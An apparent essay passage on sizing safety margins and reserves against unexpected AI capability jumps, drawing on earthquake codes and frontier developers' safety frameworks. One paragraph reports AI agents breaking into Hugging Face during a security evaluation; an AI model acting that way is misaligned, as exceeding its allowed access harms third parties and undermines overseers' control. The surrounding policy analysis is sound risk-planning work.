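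The company can therefore make a good decision without knowing what the surprise will be. Steele and Stefánsson make a similar comparison with defensive driving, which helps a driver with any pothole they fail to see. Even a perfect forecast of whether a surprise was coming would add only 1.4 to the reserve's average profit of 2.2, because the company would save the cost of 5 in the 28% of cases when nothing happened.

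The reserve is worth buying if the chance of a surprise is above 50%, so a disagreement about the 72% estimate matters only if it could bring the estimate below that threshold. The sceptic who started out expecting one surprise a decade got 54% from the same record and should still buy the reserve. The critic who accepted only three of the eight surprises got 44% and shouldn't. In this case, the decision depends on which past jumps were really surprises, not on which of the two starting assumptions is used.

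The example also assumes the reserve works against every kind of surprise. At these prices, it has to work against at least seven of the ten kinds. Spare engineers could help if a new model was unexpectedly good at hacking, but they might be useless if a rival's model suddenly made the company's main product obsolete. A planner should test a supposedly general reserve against a varied list of past surprises before relying on it.

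### Earthquakes without dates

Building codes are the best-established case of acting on a rate without a date. Nobody can predict the day of a major earthquake, but seismologists can estimate how often shaking of a given strength will occur at a given place. Eurocode 8, the European standard, recommends that ordinary buildings should survive, without collapsing, shaking that has a 10% chance of being exceeded in 50 years. If earthquakes follow a Poisson process, such shaking occurs about once every 475 years on average, since

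1 − e^(−50/475) ≈ 10%.

American building codes have generally started from rare, strong shaking, with about a 2% chance of being exceeded in 50 years. An engineer can work out from this how strong to make a building without knowing when an earthquake will come. Builders also spend more where the hazard is higher, so the rate of strong shaking affects how much they spend as well as whether they act.

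The comparison with AI is weaker in other respects. Engineers don't know when the next earthquake will happen, but they know it will shake the building, and they can test walls on a shaking table. Seismologists can also estimate how often large earthquakes happen from the number of small ones, because in most regions magnitude 5 earthquakes are about ten times as common as magnitude 6. No comparable rule relates small AI surprises to large ones. Earthquake rates also change little over the life of a building, whereas METR estimates that progress at Anthropic has recently doubled in speed. Building codes are therefore a good precedent for acting when only the timing of an event is unknown, but a poor one when we also don't know what the event will be.

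### Safety margins at AI companies

AI developers face a version of this problem between rounds of safety tests. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the policies of twelve developers, all of which use capability thresholds, meaning levels of ability that would pose severe risks without new protections. A model could unexpectedly pass such a threshold after its last test.

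Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, April 2026) sets "alert thresholds" below the dangerous level to give a warning if a model might reach that level before the next full assessment. The company may test more often or move the thresholds if models start improving too quickly for its "safety buffer". The framework doesn't give the buffer's size.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, refers to "appropriate safety margins", again without a number. OpenAI treats a single round of test results as "a lower-bound, rather than a ceiling", because better tools and prompts may later improve the same model's results. It has also treated some models as having crossed a threshold when it was "unable to rule out" that they had.

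Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since July, the company publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. If it finds that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks from misaligned behaviour or automated research than those it has already analysed publicly, it must publish an extra analysis within 30 days. The policy also has a threshold for AI-driven acceleration, which can apply if the company observes or expects a doubling in the rate of progress, so it can act before the faster progress arrives.

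A rough calculation shows how large a margin might need to be. Suppose a company tests every six months and the dangerous ability doubles every four months, roughly as METR's time horizon has done. If the ability stays on trend, it will grow by a factor of 2^(6/4), or 2.8, between tests. If a model might also arrive seven months ahead of trend, as Epoch AI estimates Claude Mythos Preview did at building attacks on software, the factor becomes 2^(13/4), or 9.5. The alarm should then go off at about a tenth of the dangerous level instead of a third. Testing every three months would reduce the factor to 5.7.

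Developers have found such margins hard to measure. An earlier version of Anthropic's policy included a buffer for a sixfold increase in scale. In notes from October 2024, Anthropic (2026) says it hadn't designed its tests in one area to establish this buffer, because "our current techniques aren't capable of giving confident buffer predictions". It considered the risk minimal while abilities improved fairly smoothly with scale, but a buffer matters most when abilities don't improve smoothly. At the same time, it lengthened the testing interval from three months to six to avoid rushed, less thorough tests, although a longer interval requires a larger buffer.

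This summer, a threshold gave OpenAI some warning. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported preliminary evidence that its model Astra might have reached the "Critical" level for hacking. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that it had. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. The early assessment gave OpenAI time to prepare stronger safeguards for the model's release.

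But a margin that applies only before release can't prevent harm during testing. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security evaluation. OpenAI has since been rewriting its main safety policy, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026).

Pausing is the most general response, since a company can do it whatever the surprise is. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* reports that Anthropic originally committed to pause if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic's current policy commits it to delay only in certain circumstances, such as when it has a highly capable model and a clear lead over its competitors. The company argues that if it paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would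 set the pace. It can still pause at other times, but planners outside the company can't count on that.

### How large a reserve?

General safeguards can be expensive. Constantin reports that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% in computing overhead. If a safeguard costs $20 and has a 72% chance of being needed, it has to prevent about $28 in losses from a surprise to break even. Critics also worry that people can use an unnamed danger to justify any expense, because they can always imagine a worse surprise.

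One reply is to base the size of the reserve on a measured rate of surprises. Suppose each reserve can deal with only one surprise, so a second is useful only if at least two surprises arrive in the two years. The calculation that gave a 72% chance of at least one surprise gives a 39% chance of at least two. A second reserve would save 3.9 on average and cost 5, so the company should buy only one. If surprises arrived twice as fast, the chance of at least two would rise to 72%, and a second reserve would be worth buying.

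The company can also use the same rule to decide when to stop paying. Each year without a surprise lowers the estimated rate. After about twelve more such years, the chance of a surprise in the next two would fall to 50%, and the first reserve would no longer be worth its cost. If the company sets out this calculation in advance, it can't use the fear of surprises to justify whatever it likes.

But the expected saving depends on how much harm a surprise would do as well as on the rate of surprises. Someone who gives a 0.01% chance to a surprise that costs a million adds 100 to the expected loss, which is enough to justify many reserves. A record of ordinary surprises can't refute that claim, but the person making it needs evidence about the particular danger and can't rely on a prediction that doesn't name it.

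Outsiders can't yet check whether AI developers' margins match the rate of surprises. One review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, finds that the company still relies on internal judgment with limited external accountability. A developer could make such a check possible by publishing the size of its margin and how often its models have improved by more than that margin between tests.
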